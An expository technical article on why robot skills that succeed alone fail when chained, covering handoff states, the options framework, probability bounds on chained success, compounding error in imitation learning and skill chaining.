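# Distribution shift at handoffs between chained learned skills

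## Skills, start states and handoffs

Robots often carry out a long task by running several learned skills one after another. For example, one skill opens a drawer and the next puts a bowl inside it. Engineers usually train and test each skill separately, from start states prepared for it. In the chain, every skill after the first starts from whatever state the robot and the room are in when the previous skill stops. That state may be unlike any the engineers tested, so a skill that works reliably alone can fail in the chain.

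Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, describe a case in a simulated kitchen. A robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and then push a plate to the front of the stove. It does both jobs well when each begins in a tidy kitchen. When the jobs are chained, the drawer stays open after the first, and the arm runs into it while making its usual movement towards the plate. Returning the arm to its standard pose before the push does not help, because the drawer is still in the way.

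The first skill did exactly what its test required. As Zhang and his co-authors put it, the first skill was done but the second was not ready. The handoff is the moment when one skill stops and the next takes control. Some of the literature calls it a "seam". In machine learning, distribution shift occurs when a system meets data in use that differ from the data it learned from. At a handoff, those data are start states. In *BOSS*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use "observation space shift" for cases where an earlier skill changes what the cameras show in ways that should not matter to the next skill.

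### Policies and how robots learn them

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines it as a function π, where π(*s*, *a*) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. For a robot that handles objects, *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) divides the state into the states of the robot, its general surroundings and each relevant object. A real robot seldom has access to all of this, so its policy works from observations, typically camera images and readings from the joints and gripper.

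In reinforcement learning, a robot learns a policy by trial and error. The environment returns a number, the reward, after each action, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Training often proceeds in episodes. Sutton and his co-authors describe each episode as ending with a reset to a standard state or distribution of states. The designer therefore fixes the start states before learning begins.

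Imitation learning replaces the reward with demonstrations, which people often record by steering the robot remotely. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the usual objective, which is to choose the policy parameters that minimise the average of −log π(*a* | *o*) over the recorded pairs of observation *o* and action *a*. This makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible under the policy, but it constrains the policy only on observations like the recorded ones. If nobody demonstrated pushing a plate past an open drawer, the policy has no example of it to learn from.

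Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies, built on models pretrained on images and text, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. A single VLA can have many skills. The handoff is then a change in the instruction given to the same network, for example from "open the middle drawer" to "push the plate to the front of the stove". The kitchen robot above used a VLA called π0.5 as a frozen policy, meaning its parameters stayed fixed after training, so it could not learn from the collision.

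### A skill as an option

A policy alone does not settle when a skill may start or when it should stop. The standard way to add this is the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in 1999. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set *I*, the states in which the option is available;
- a policy π, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state *s* the probability β(*s*) that the option stops there.

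The agent may select an option if the current state is in the option's initiation set *I*. The policy then picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state *s*′. The option stops with probability β(*s*′); otherwise, the policy picks another action. Once the option stops, the agent can select a new one. Sutton and colleagues give the example of opening a door. The policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, the termination condition ends the option once the door has opened, and the initiation set limits the option to states in which there is a door.

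A skill can stop without succeeding. In another of their examples, a mobile robot docks with its battery charger, and its policy covers only states in which the charger is in sight. The option stops when the robot has docked or has lost sight of the charger, and a designer can add a time limit. Quartey notes that a skill in a chain may stop through success, timeout or failure, so stopping does not establish that it has done its job. It is therefore useful to reserve the term termination set for the states in which a skill's *successful* runs end.

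The 1999 paper also defines how to run two options in sequence. The agent runs option *a* until it terminates, then runs option *b*, but skips *b* if *a* ended in a state outside *b*'s initiation set. So the framework has included a check at every handoff from the beginning. However, the check prevents a bad handoff only if the initiation set excludes the states where *b* would fail. Suppose the designer of the kitchen robot allows the pushing skill to start whenever a plate is on the table. If the drawer is open and a plate is on the table, the check passes and the arm hits the drawer.

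### Declared, real and tested start states

Designers often declare an initiation set without seriously estimating where the skill works. In their overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that researchers commonly let an option start anywhere in the state space. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) notes the same about many of the papers that followed the 1999 work. It finds smaller sets useful mainly for saving computation, since a planner then has fewer options to consider in each state. A set chosen to save computation gives no information about whether the skill would succeed.

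Robots that plan with symbols use a more careful kind of declaration, the precondition, but it can miss the same things. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill that moves a bowl to a cabinet, with the precondition that the bowl is on the table. The precondition doesn't specify that the bowl must be empty, since a person or a robot can move a full bowl too. But the policy was trained on images of an empty bowl. If an earlier skill has put a potato in the bowl, the precondition holds, but the images are unlike anything in the training data. The robot can't simply take the potato out, because that would undo the earlier skill's work.

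From here on, "initiation set" means the set of states from which a skill can actually succeed, unless the word "declared" comes before it. This actual set is what matters at a handoff. Its boundary is rarely sharp. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that a run started in state *s* succeeds. The initiation set is then the set of states where *p*(*s*) exceeds some threshold, say 0.9, and its size depends on how much risk the user accepts. The skill's description is not enough to determine this set. As Kroemer and colleagues point out, a person can state the conditions from which a skill *should* work, but the actual conditions depend on what the robot can do. The direct way to find them is to run the skill from many different states, record which runs succeed, and fit a classifier to the results. Skill-chaining methods do this as part of learning.

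Most skills never get such a survey and are tested from only one distribution of states, the validated start states. The isolated success rate is the average of *p*(*s*) over that distribution. The chained success rate is how often the skill succeeds from the states where it actually starts in the chain, given that all earlier skills succeeded. A high isolated rate is good evidence about the tested states and others much like them, but it is not evidence that the skill will succeed or fail from the rest. In the kitchen of Zhang and colleagues, the skill that turns on the stove works perfectly well with the middle drawer open, because the arm's path runs clear of the drawer, while the skill that pushes the plate does not. This difference could not have been predicted from the two skills' isolated test results.

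### How engineers test a skill on its own

To test a skill, a person or program usually puts the robot and the objects into a start state, runs the skill, judges whether it succeeded, then resets everything and repeats. The result is a count of successes.

In simulation the reset is exact. LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated manipulation tasks and the source of the kitchen above, comes with a list of initial states for each task. *NF-VLA* (2026) follows the common protocol of running fifty episodes on each of forty tasks, using each supplied initial state once, and its policy completed 1,967 of the 2,000 episodes. But those initial states vary very little. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks keep the instruction, scene, objects and success criterion of the training tasks and change only the objects' initial positions, by amounts too small to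 notice by eye. When they moved the target object further, two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero success beyond a displacement of 0.2 units. The stronger π0.5 kept some success up to roughly 0.4 units and then failed as well.

A policy's success can also depend on the robot's starting pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes. On altered versions of the tasks, its success rate was 94.92% with changed lighting and 94.05% with changed background textures, but only 65.67% with changed camera viewpoints and 60.77% with changed robot start states. The alterations differ in severity, so the figures do not prove that changes in pose are inherently harder to handle than changes in lighting. They do show that a policy can succeed nearly every time from the standard starts and still fail often from others.

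A person usually sets up the scene by hand before every run on a real robot, as *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) notes about the established benchmarks. People often allow only modest variation between runs. In *GenPA* (2026), a robot unplugs a connector from one hub and inserts it into another. The gripper's start position shifts by at most 5 cm along each axis between trials, and its orientation stays the same.

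*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends matching start scenes closely, with image overlays or marks on the table, because otherwise a comparison between two policies may only reflect which one got the easier starts. In the paper's own tests of two shirt-folding policies, success varied with the initial condition. The policies had overall success rates of 72% and 80% across five initial conditions, but both always succeeded from three of them and mostly failed from a fourth. After the laboratory was reorganised, one of the policies failed in all eight runs from initial conditions in which it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. Matching the starts makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the test a poor guide to how a policy will perform in a chain, where nobody arranges the scene before each skill begins.

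Automation does not necessarily change this. *AutoEval* (2025) replaces the person with a learned reset policy. It presents as an advantage that the policy returns the objects to much the same spread of positions in every evaluation. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) drop resets, so each run starts in the scene that the last one left. Success rates were lower than in their hand-reset trials (13.1% against 31.6% for the best policy), but the tasks were different, so the gap does not measure the effect of starting from a leftover scene. These runs are also easier than a chain in one respect, because a vision-language model proposes a task that suits the current scene, whereas a chain's next skill has to run on whatever scene it gets.

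### What can differ at a handoff

Handoff states are the states in which the next skill starts when the chain runs. Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, write *D*ᵢ for the distribution of start states from which skill *i* learned, and *T*ᵢ₋₁ for the distribution of states in which the previous skill ends. Skill *i* starts from a state drawn from *D*ᵢ when it runs alone but from *T*ᵢ₋₁ in the chain, and nothing in training each skill separately makes the two distributions match. Whatever happens between the skills changes the handoff states again. Many systems re-home the arm (return it to a standard pose), which removes differences in the arm but leaves the objects where they are.

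Without re-homing, the arm starts each skill where the previous one ended. After opening a drawer, it is beside the handle instead of above the table. It may also still be moving, whereas a reset normally leaves it at rest. The gripper may be closed or still holding an object that the previous skill was meant to release, or an object may have slipped out and landed somewhere unexpected.

The objects and furniture also stay as the previous skill left them. The object the next skill must grasp may have moved, other objects may be in the way, and doors and drawers may be open. Some of these changes are the purpose of the earlier skill. An open drawer can block a plate from being pushed, but it has to be open before a bowl can go in, so a robot cannot simply restore the whole scene after each step.

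Finally, the camera images change, partly because of the other changes. A wrist camera's view depends on where the previous skill left the arm, and the arm can hide an object from a camera fixed in the room. An open drawer both changes the image and blocks the arm's path, so it is hard to tell from a failure alone whether an unfamiliar image or a physical obstacle caused it. Later experiments in simulated kitchens separate these causes by changing one while holding the others fixed.

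These differences accumulate. An open drawer stays open until a later skill closes it, so if the robot opens a drawer, puts a potato in a bowl and then moves the bowl, the third skill has to work with the drawer open and the potato in the bowl. Its handoff states depend on the whole sequence before it, not just the last skill. Testing every sequence in advance soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a library of only ten skills allows 5,040 different four-step orders.

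## Why success rates measured skill by skill do not predict the chain

Engineers commonly estimate how often a chain will succeed by multiplying the success rates of its skills, each measured in isolation. This gives about 90% for a chain of five skills that each succeed 98% of the time. The product can be exactly right even if the skills don't fail independently, provided that each skill's rate is measured from the states it starts in when all the earlier skills in the chain have succeeded.

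### The exact product and the usual one

Write *A*ᵢ for the event that skill *i* succeeds. By the definition of conditional probability, a chain of *n* skills succeeds with probability

P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × … × P(*A*ₙ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ₋₁).

The chain's success rate is always the product of the first skill's success rate from where the chain begins and the chained success rate of every later skill.

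Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, report results for a simulated arm that reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it. In 450 chained runs, reaching succeeded 430 times (95.6%), grasping in 392 of those 430 (91.2%) and lifting in 386 of those 392 (98.5%), so 85.8% of runs completed the chain. Measured in isolation, the three skills had success rates of 97.8%, 94.0% and 98.7%, which multiply to 90.7%. The gap is small, probably because the team trained grasping and lifting from states left by the previous skill. About two fifths of the gap comes from reaching, which has no handoff before it, so a difference between isolated and chained results is not necessarily caused by a handoff.

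Let *f*(*s*) = 1 − *p*(*s*) be the probability that a skill fails from state *s*. Let *D* be the skill's validated start distribution, and *H* the distribution of its handoff states given that all earlier skills succeeded. Write *F*(*D*) and *F*(*H*) for the average of *f* over each. The skill's success rate is 1 − *F*(*D*) in isolation and 1 − *F*(*H*) in the chain, as long as the state includes everything from earlier in the run that affects the skill. The function *f* is the same in both cases because the skill is the same. The error in the usual product comes from averaging *f* over *D* instead of *H*.

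This error can also make the estimate too low. Suppose half of all kitchens are easy and half are hard, and every skill always succeeds in an easy kitchen but only 80% of the time in a hard one. Tested in isolation across both kinds, each skill succeeds 90% of the time, and multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 12% for a chain of twenty skills. The robot actually completes the chain every time in easy kitchens and about 1% of the time in hard ones, or 51% of the time overall. The runs that get past the early skills come mostly from easy kitchens, so *H* contains a larger share of easy kitchens than *D* does.

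*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests software agents built on language models on long sequences of dependent requests to other programs. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on the subtasks alone. Multiplying that rate over a chain of twenty predicts about 35% success, but the model achieved 72.7%. One likely reason is that a model that succeeds at the early subtasks in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones. The other is that the chain's grader skips some of the intermediate checks that the separate tests include. The product of isolated success rates is therefore not an upper limit on a chain's success rate, although robotics papers sometimes treat it as one.

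### How much worse handoff states can be

Without some relation between the distributions, *F*(*H*) can be as high as 1, or certain failure, however low *F*(*D*) is. Two simple bounds show what kind of relation would limit how far *F*(*H*) can exceed *F*(*D*).

Let *d*(*s*) and *h*(*s*) be the densities of *D* and *H*. The difference in failure rates is

*F*(*H*) − *F*(*D*) = ∫ *f*(*s*) [*h*(*s*) − *d*(*s*)] d*s*.

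States where *h* is smaller than *d* contribute nothing positive, so leaving them out can only make the right-hand side larger. In the remaining states *f* is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 also makes the right-hand side larger or leaves it unchanged. What is left is the integral of *h* − *d* over the states where *h* exceeds *d*. This quantity is the total variation distance, TV(*D*, *H*). It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *D* and *H* give to any one set of states. Hence

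*F*(*H*) ≤ *F*(*D*) + TV(*D*, *H*).

The bound is uninformative once the right-hand side reaches 1, which always happens if *D* and *H* have no states in common. If the drawer is always closed in the tests and always open at the handoff, the distance is 1 for both the skill that turns on the stove and the skill that pushes the plate, although only the plate skill fails. The distance does not depend on whether a difference matters to the skill or how large the difference is. A simulator's fixed list of start states has no overlap with a handoff state that is a millimetre from the nearest one. To get a useful number, an engineer has to decide which differences to ignore, for example by treating all positions within a centimetre as one state. This assumes that the skill's success rate hardly changes within a centimetre, which is plausible for pushing a plate but less so for inserting a plug.

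The other bound compares densities. Suppose that *h*(*s*) ≤ *C* × *d*(*s*) for every state, so that no state is more than *C* times as common at the handoff as in the tests. Then

*F*(*H*) = ∫ *f*(*s*) *h*(*s*) d*s* ≤ *C* ∫ *f*(*s*) *d*(*s*) d*s* = *C* × *F*(*D*).

Here, reducing a skill's failure rate in isolation lowers the whole bound in proportion. The bound is uninformative once *C* × *F*(*D*) reaches 1, which happens at *C* = 50 for a skill that fails 2% of the time. It is also uninformative if even a small part of *H* lies where the engineers never tested, because then no finite *C* exists.

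Which bound is tighter depends on how the handoff states differ from the tested states. If the engineers tested a skill evenly across a region and the previous skill leaves the cup evenly spread over one third of it, then *C* is 3 and a 2% failure rate can rise to at most 6%. The total variation distance is two thirds, so the first inequality gives a limit of almost 69%. If instead 5% of the handoff states lie outside the tested region and the rest match the tests, *C* is infinite, but the total variation bound is 7%.

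In practice, nobody knows *H* before running at least part of the chain, and comparing distributions of camera images is hard. An engineer who runs the whole chain often enough can count the successes directly and needs neither inequality. But running only the earlier skills is enough to check whether the handoff states resemble the tested ones.

### Five skills at 98%

Return to the five skills with isolated success rates of 98%. Suppose that 85% of the handoff states before each later skill resemble its tests, and that the skill succeeds from these 98% of the time. The other 15% fall outside the tested region, perhaps because an object has moved too far, and there the skill succeeds only 20% of the time. Its chained success rate is then

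0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.863.

The first skill still starts from its validated states, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.863⁴, or about 54%. Multiplying the isolated rates gives a prediction of 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Each isolated rate is accurate, so more trials of the same kind would make this wrong prediction more precise without correcting it.

The total variation distance in this example is 0.15, so the bound limits each later skill's failure rate to 17% and guarantees a chain success rate of at least 0.98 × 0.83⁴, or about 47%. The true rate is not much higher, because the skill fails from most of the untested states. The density bound gives no guarantee here, because *C* is infinite.

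The example also shows which improvements would help the chain most. Making every skill perfect on its own tests would raise the chain's success rate only from 54% to 60%. Reducing the untested share of handoff states from 15% to 5% would raise it to 77%. Training the skills to succeed 80% of the time from the untested states, with the share still at 15%, would raise it to 81%. Neither of these two larger improvements would change the success rates measured skill by skill.

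### What a perfect test record proves

An engineer might test a skill many times to show that it rarely fails. If the skill's true failure rate is *q*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

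But this bound applies to *F*(*D*), not *F*(*H*). If 15% of the handoff states lie outside the tested region and the rest resemble the tests, the skill's failure rate in the chain could still be as high as about 16%. Another 2,700 perfect trials from the same start states would lower the 1% bound to 0.1%, but the failure rate in the chain could still be about 15%.

The rule also requires independent trials. If a policy does nearly the same thing each time it starts from the same state, three hundred runs from fifty fixed start states may carry little more information than fifty runs. In the extreme case, the limit is 3/50, or 6%. *APIFlow-Bench* makes a similar correction for the opposite result, tasks that none of nineteen models passed. Treating all nineteen as independent gives an upper limit of 14.6% on the share of such models that could pass. Many of the nineteen are closely related,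 though, and counting them as only about seven independent models raises the limit to 34.8%.

Small robot tests leave even more uncertainty about failure rates. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested household skills from prepared start states in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. A door-opening skill succeeded in 7 of 7 runs and a placing skill in 6 of 6. At 95% confidence, the door-opening skill could still fail up to 35% of the time and the placing skill up to 39%. Rui, Zuo and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rates.

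### Compounding error in imitation learning

A policy that learns from demonstrations can drift from its training states within a single skill. It makes a small mistake, arrives in a state slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, and is then more likely to make another. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the standard analysis of this compounding error.

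The theorem applies to an expert and a learned policy that each act for *T* steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at every step. Averaged over the states the expert visits, the learned policy has probability ε of choosing a different action from the expert. The learned policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε.

The proof relies on the fact that the learned policy visits the same states as the expert until its first mistake. Its chance of making a mistake during a run of *T* steps is therefore at most *T*ε. After a mistake, in the worst case, it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives *T*²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost can be as high as 10, whereas it would be 0.1 if each mistake added one unit and had no effect on later states.

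This is the total variation bound applied at every step, with the expert's states in place of *D* and the learned policy's own states in place of *H*. At any step, the total variation distance between the two state distributions is at most the probability that the policy has already made a mistake. The bound is tight, because in some problems the cost does grow this fast.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. It then runs the policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy visited, adds these states and actions to the data, and trains a new policy on all the data collected so far. It repeats this several times and keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The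 training data therefore come to include the states that the policy's mistakes lead to.

The error rate ε is now measured on the states that the policy itself visits, which changes the bound. To prove the new bound, suppose the learned policy acts for the first *t* steps and the expert acts for the rest. Letting the policy act for one more step changes the total cost only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert acts from then on. Summed over all *T* steps, the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most *uT*ε. The full guarantee for DAgger also includes a small constant and requires enough rounds of training.

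When the expert can quickly recover from any mistake, *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². But *u* can be as large as *T* if a single mistake can ruin the whole run, such as a robot dropping a glass, and the bound then grows as *T*² again.

Ross and Bagnell had also proposed forward training, which is even closer to a chain of skills. It trains a separate policy for each time step on the states that the earlier policies produce. With skills in place of time steps, this means training each skill on its handoff states. Ross and colleagues consider forward training impractical for long tasks because it needs a policy for every time step, but a chain may have only three or four skills.

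### Newer results on long tasks and continuous actions

Later theory has changed the picture of when errors compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behaviour cloning with its usual log-probability objective can avoid the growth with *T* altogether. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and *R*, and that the learner chooses among a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. After *n* demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

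8*R* × log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*.

If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, then *R* is 1 for every completed attempt, however many steps it takes.

The proof considers the probability that the learned policy and the expert would disagree anywhere during a run. This probability is the same whichever of them acts, because both follow the same path until their first disagreement. The proof can therefore move from the expert's states to the learned policy's without adding a factor of *T*, whereas the older analysis bounded the error per step and then multiplied.

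If the policy has separate parameters for each time step, log|Π| grows with *T*, so the dependence on length returns. More importantly for chains, the theorem assumes demonstrations of the whole task from its real start states. Engineers who train each skill separately, from scenes they have prepared, have no demonstrations that pass through the handoffs. The theorem then applies to each skill from its own validated start states, but does not cover the states between skills.

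Robot arms have continuous actions, so a learned movement never exactly equals the demonstrated one. If any difference counts as a mistake, ε is 1 and the bound of Ross and Bagnell gives no useful limit. The difficulty is not only in how mistakes are counted. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some problems with a smooth, deterministic expert, any smooth, deterministic learned policy has a larger error in use than on the expert's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even in systems where the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially fast.

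The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and demonstrations too limited to tell the systems apart. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not imitate either expert. Any policy the learner chooses to imitate well destabilises at least one of the systems, and small errors then grow.

This worst-case result does not contradict Foster and colleagues, who found no loss with longer runs when they trained a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. A learner may avoid exponential growth in error if the expert's data cover a broad enough range of states, which is similar to keeping *C* small. More complex policies can also help. On a system designed to be difficult, ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors, while a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually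 removing noise, did better. Action chunking, here executing four or eight actions at a time without a new observation, improved it further. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

Researchers still disagree about how action chunking helps. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues find in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that it reduces compounding error. But on ninety LIBERO tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from a slightly old observation did as well as chunking did. The benefit there seems to come from acting on older observations rather than from committing to a sequence.

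Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to a policy's actions in twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether their effects grew or shrank. The measurements clearly showed shrinking in only a few states. Where they were conclusive, growth was common, and letting the policy choose new actions after the error seldom reversed it. This suggests that an error late in one skill of a chain will often persist until the handoff.

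### How a handoff differs from a compounding error

Compounding error and handoff failure both arise because earlier actions determine later states, and they can occur together. *SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes small prediction errors that build up during one skill until the robot's hand ends in a position unlike any starting position in the next skill's training.

However, a handoff can fail even if the first skill makes no mistakes. In the kitchen example, a robot that copies the demonstrator perfectly still leaves the drawer open, and the next skill learned with it closed. The theory above describes a different problem, which disappears when the error rate is zero because the learned policy then behaves exactly like the expert. Rui and colleagues also distinguish a shift within one policy from a shift between two.

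The problem also occurs without imitation learning. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses skills that a language model writes as programs. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug on a plate and then place a pudding. The mug ended up on the plate in all ten runs, but the robot completed the whole task only once. In a failed run that the team examined, the mug stayed on the plate, but the program could not find the pudding.

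The choice of remedy depends on whether errors arise at handoffs or compound within a skill. Applying DAgger to each skill separately, always from its validated start states, teaches the skill to recover from its own mistakes but does not expose it to the states the previous skill leaves behind. A chain has only a few handoffs, and the controller knows when each one occurs, so it can check or correct the state then. Compounding errors are harder to handle this way because it is harder to identify when they occur.

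### Measuring the gap

Several papers define a metric for the difference between a chain's measured success rate, *S*, and its predicted success rate, *S*\*, which is the product of the skills' isolated success rates.

Tamura and colleagues use composition efficiency, *S*/*S*\*, where *S* is the chain's measured success rate and *S*\* is the product of its skills' separate success rates. A value of 1 means that the chain does as well as the product predicts. In BOSS, Yang and colleagues call *S*\* the "Chain Upper Bound" and report a "Delta to Upper Bound Ratio", (*S*\* − *S*)/*S*\*. This equals 1 minus the composition efficiency, so a positive value means a loss. Chen and colleagues propose subtracting the chained success rate from the isolated one. Doing this for each skill can show which handoff causes the loss, which a figure for the whole chain cannot.

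| Measure | Formula | Value if there is no gap | Value for the five skills above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition efficiency | *S* / *S*\* | 1 | 0.60 |
| Delta to Upper Bound Ratio | (*S*\* − *S*) / *S*\* | 0 | 0.40 |
| Isolated minus chained success | (1 − *F*(*D*)) − (1 − *F*(*H*)) | 0 | 11.7 percentage points for each later skill |

The ratios are undefined when *S*\* is zero, which happens if any skill never succeeded in its own tests. Tamura and colleagues leave such cases out. Yang and colleagues plot them as 0%, which a reader could mistake for a chain that lost nothing. Subtraction avoids dividing by zero, but a loss of 10 points is modest for a skill that succeeds 98% of the time alone and severe for one that succeeds 15% of the time.

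All three measures require comparable tests. Rui and colleagues judged isolated skills with a vision-language model and human review, but judged whole tasks by the simulator's criterion. Part of any gap between the two success rates could therefore come from the difference in scoring.

Random variation can be larger than the effect of interest. In one task from Tamura and colleagues, a robot hand reaches for a nut, unscrews it and puts it in a container. Twenty trials of each skill gave success rates of 85%, 75% and 30%, so *S*\* was 19%. When a method steered the hand towards better handoff states, the full chain succeeded in 3 of 20 runs, a composition efficiency of 79%. One more success would have raised the efficiency to 105%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 52%.

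Such a ratio can be very uncertain. For a success rate *p* estimated from *m* independent runs, the squared relative error is about (1 − *p*)/(*mp*). Summing this over the three skills and the chain, then taking the square root, gives a relative error of about 65% and an approximate 95% interval for the efficiency of 0.2 to 2.8. Without steering, the chain succeeded in none of 20 runs, which is compatible with an efficiency of about 0.7. The trials on this task alone are therefore only weak evidence that steering helped. The evidence is much stronger across all three of the paper's tasks, where 16 of 60 runs succeeded with steering and 3 of 60 without it.

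The uncertainty is much smaller when the skills are reliable. If engineers ran the chain and each of the five skills in the earlier example fifty times, they could expect an interval of about 0.46 to 0.79 around the true efficiency of 0.60, which would be enough to establish a loss.

A skill's success rate within a chain is also hard to measure, because only runs in which all earlier skills succeeded count. *CSO* (2026) reports a real robot that puts a cube into a bowl and then the bowl onto a plate. With the weakest of four methods, the first stage succeeded 20% of the time, and the second succeeded in 25% of the runs that reached it. The percentages are consistent with twenty runs per method, which would make the 25% one success in four attempts. With the best method, the second stage succeeded in 50% of the runs that reached it, or six of twelve on the same assumption. To measure a late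 handoff well, engineers must either run the chain many more times or save the states in which the earlier skills end and start the next skill from those.

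## Skill chaining: learning where each skill can start and must stop

Skill chaining learns skills in reverse order. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal, finds out where that skill works, and then trains the preceding skill to end there. Most methods, as Klissarov and colleagues note, try to make skills fit together only after learning them. Konidaris and Barto introduced skill chaining in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (2009). Roboticists had long arranged controllers so that each one brought the robot to where the next could take over, but they usually knew the controllers and their start regions in advance, whereas skill chaining learns both.

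### Building the chain from the goal

The agent begins with a function *T*₀(*s*) that equals 1 in states where the task is complete and 0 elsewhere. It then takes these steps:

1. It creates a skill with *T*₀ as its termination condition and trains the policy by reinforcement learning, adding a bonus to the task's own rewards for reaching the target.
2. It estimates the skill's initiation set by fitting a classifier *Î*₀(*s*) to the outcomes of its runs.
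3. It creates a second skill with *Î*₀ as its termination condition. This skill earns its bonus, and stops, on entering the region where the first skill works.
4. It repeats the process until the estimated initiation set of some skill contains the task's start state.

Suppose a robot has to travel along a 9-metre corridor to a charger at the far end. Its docking skill needs the charger in view, so it works only from the 6-metre mark onwards. The robot learns this region and makes it the target of a middle skill, which follows a painted line that begins at 3 metres. The middle skill therefore works from 3 metres onwards, and this region becomes the target of a third skill, which works from the entrance and completes the chain. The robot runs the skills in the opposite order to the one in which it learned them.

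If a task has several start positions, the agent can create more than one skill for the same target, and the chain becomes a tree. The agent also learns when to use each skill, so it may skip one or choose single actions instead.

### Why the skills fit together

Suppose every initiation set has a threshold of 90% and, for now, that the classifiers are exact. The middle skill then succeeds only if it ends in a state where docking works at least 90% of the time. Docking's chained success rate is therefore at least 90%, and the probability that all three skills succeed is at least 0.9³, or about 73%.

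This argument does not require the handoff states to resemble the validated start states, because the threshold holds for every state in the initiation set, not just on average. However, Nouri and colleagues point out that skill chaining identifies feasible handoff states but does not control which ones the earlier skill produces. For example, docking might succeed 90% of the time from one part of its initiation set and 99% from another, but the middle skill gets the same bonus for ending in either part.

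### The Pinball experiment

Konidaris and Barto tested the method in Pinball, a simulated game in which an agent steers a ball around obstacles and into a hole. The state consists of four numbers, the ball's position and velocity along each of two axes. At each step the agent can slightly change the velocity along one axis, for a reward of −5, or leave it alone, for a reward of −1. Reaching the hole earns a reward of 10,000.

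Each new skill learned from the agent's other experience for ten episodes before the agent could run it. After that, if a run reached its target within 250 steps, every state along its path became a positive example for the classifier. If the run failed, its start state became a negative example. Once the classifier's weights had nearly stopped changing, its region became a target for another skill. Konidaris and Barto then restricted the region to points within 0.1 of a positive example, because a small change in the ball's path can decide whether it hits an obstacle.

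The results are averages over 100 runs. By episode 50, agents using skill chaining earned significantly higher returns than agents without skills, and by episode 250 they found consistently good solutions. In a second layout, with two possible start positions, they did slightly worse than agents without skills at first and then far better. Another group of agents began with skills that skill chaining had learned over 250 earlier episodes. In their first episodes, these agents earned far more than agents without skills eventually averaged, which suggests that the advantage came from the skills rather than from the process of learning them.

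The experiment is weaker evidence about handoffs. Konidaris and Barto report total return, not how often each skill succeeded after the one before it. They attribute the gain mainly to each skill having to represent only a small part of the problem. The agents also sometimes replaced a poor skill with single actions, so a high return does not prove that every handoff worked.

### Errors at the edge of a region

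The guarantee depends on the classifier being right where the handoffs occur. Suppose the docking classifier accepts every position from 5.5 metres onwards, although docking works only from 6 metres. The classifier is wrong on half a metre of a nine-metre corridor, so it is about 94% accurate. But the middle skill stops at 5.5 metres, as soon as it enters the accepted region, so docking fails every time. A classifier's average accuracy can be as misleading as an isolated success rate, because skills tend to stop at the edge of the accepted region, where the classifier is least reliable.

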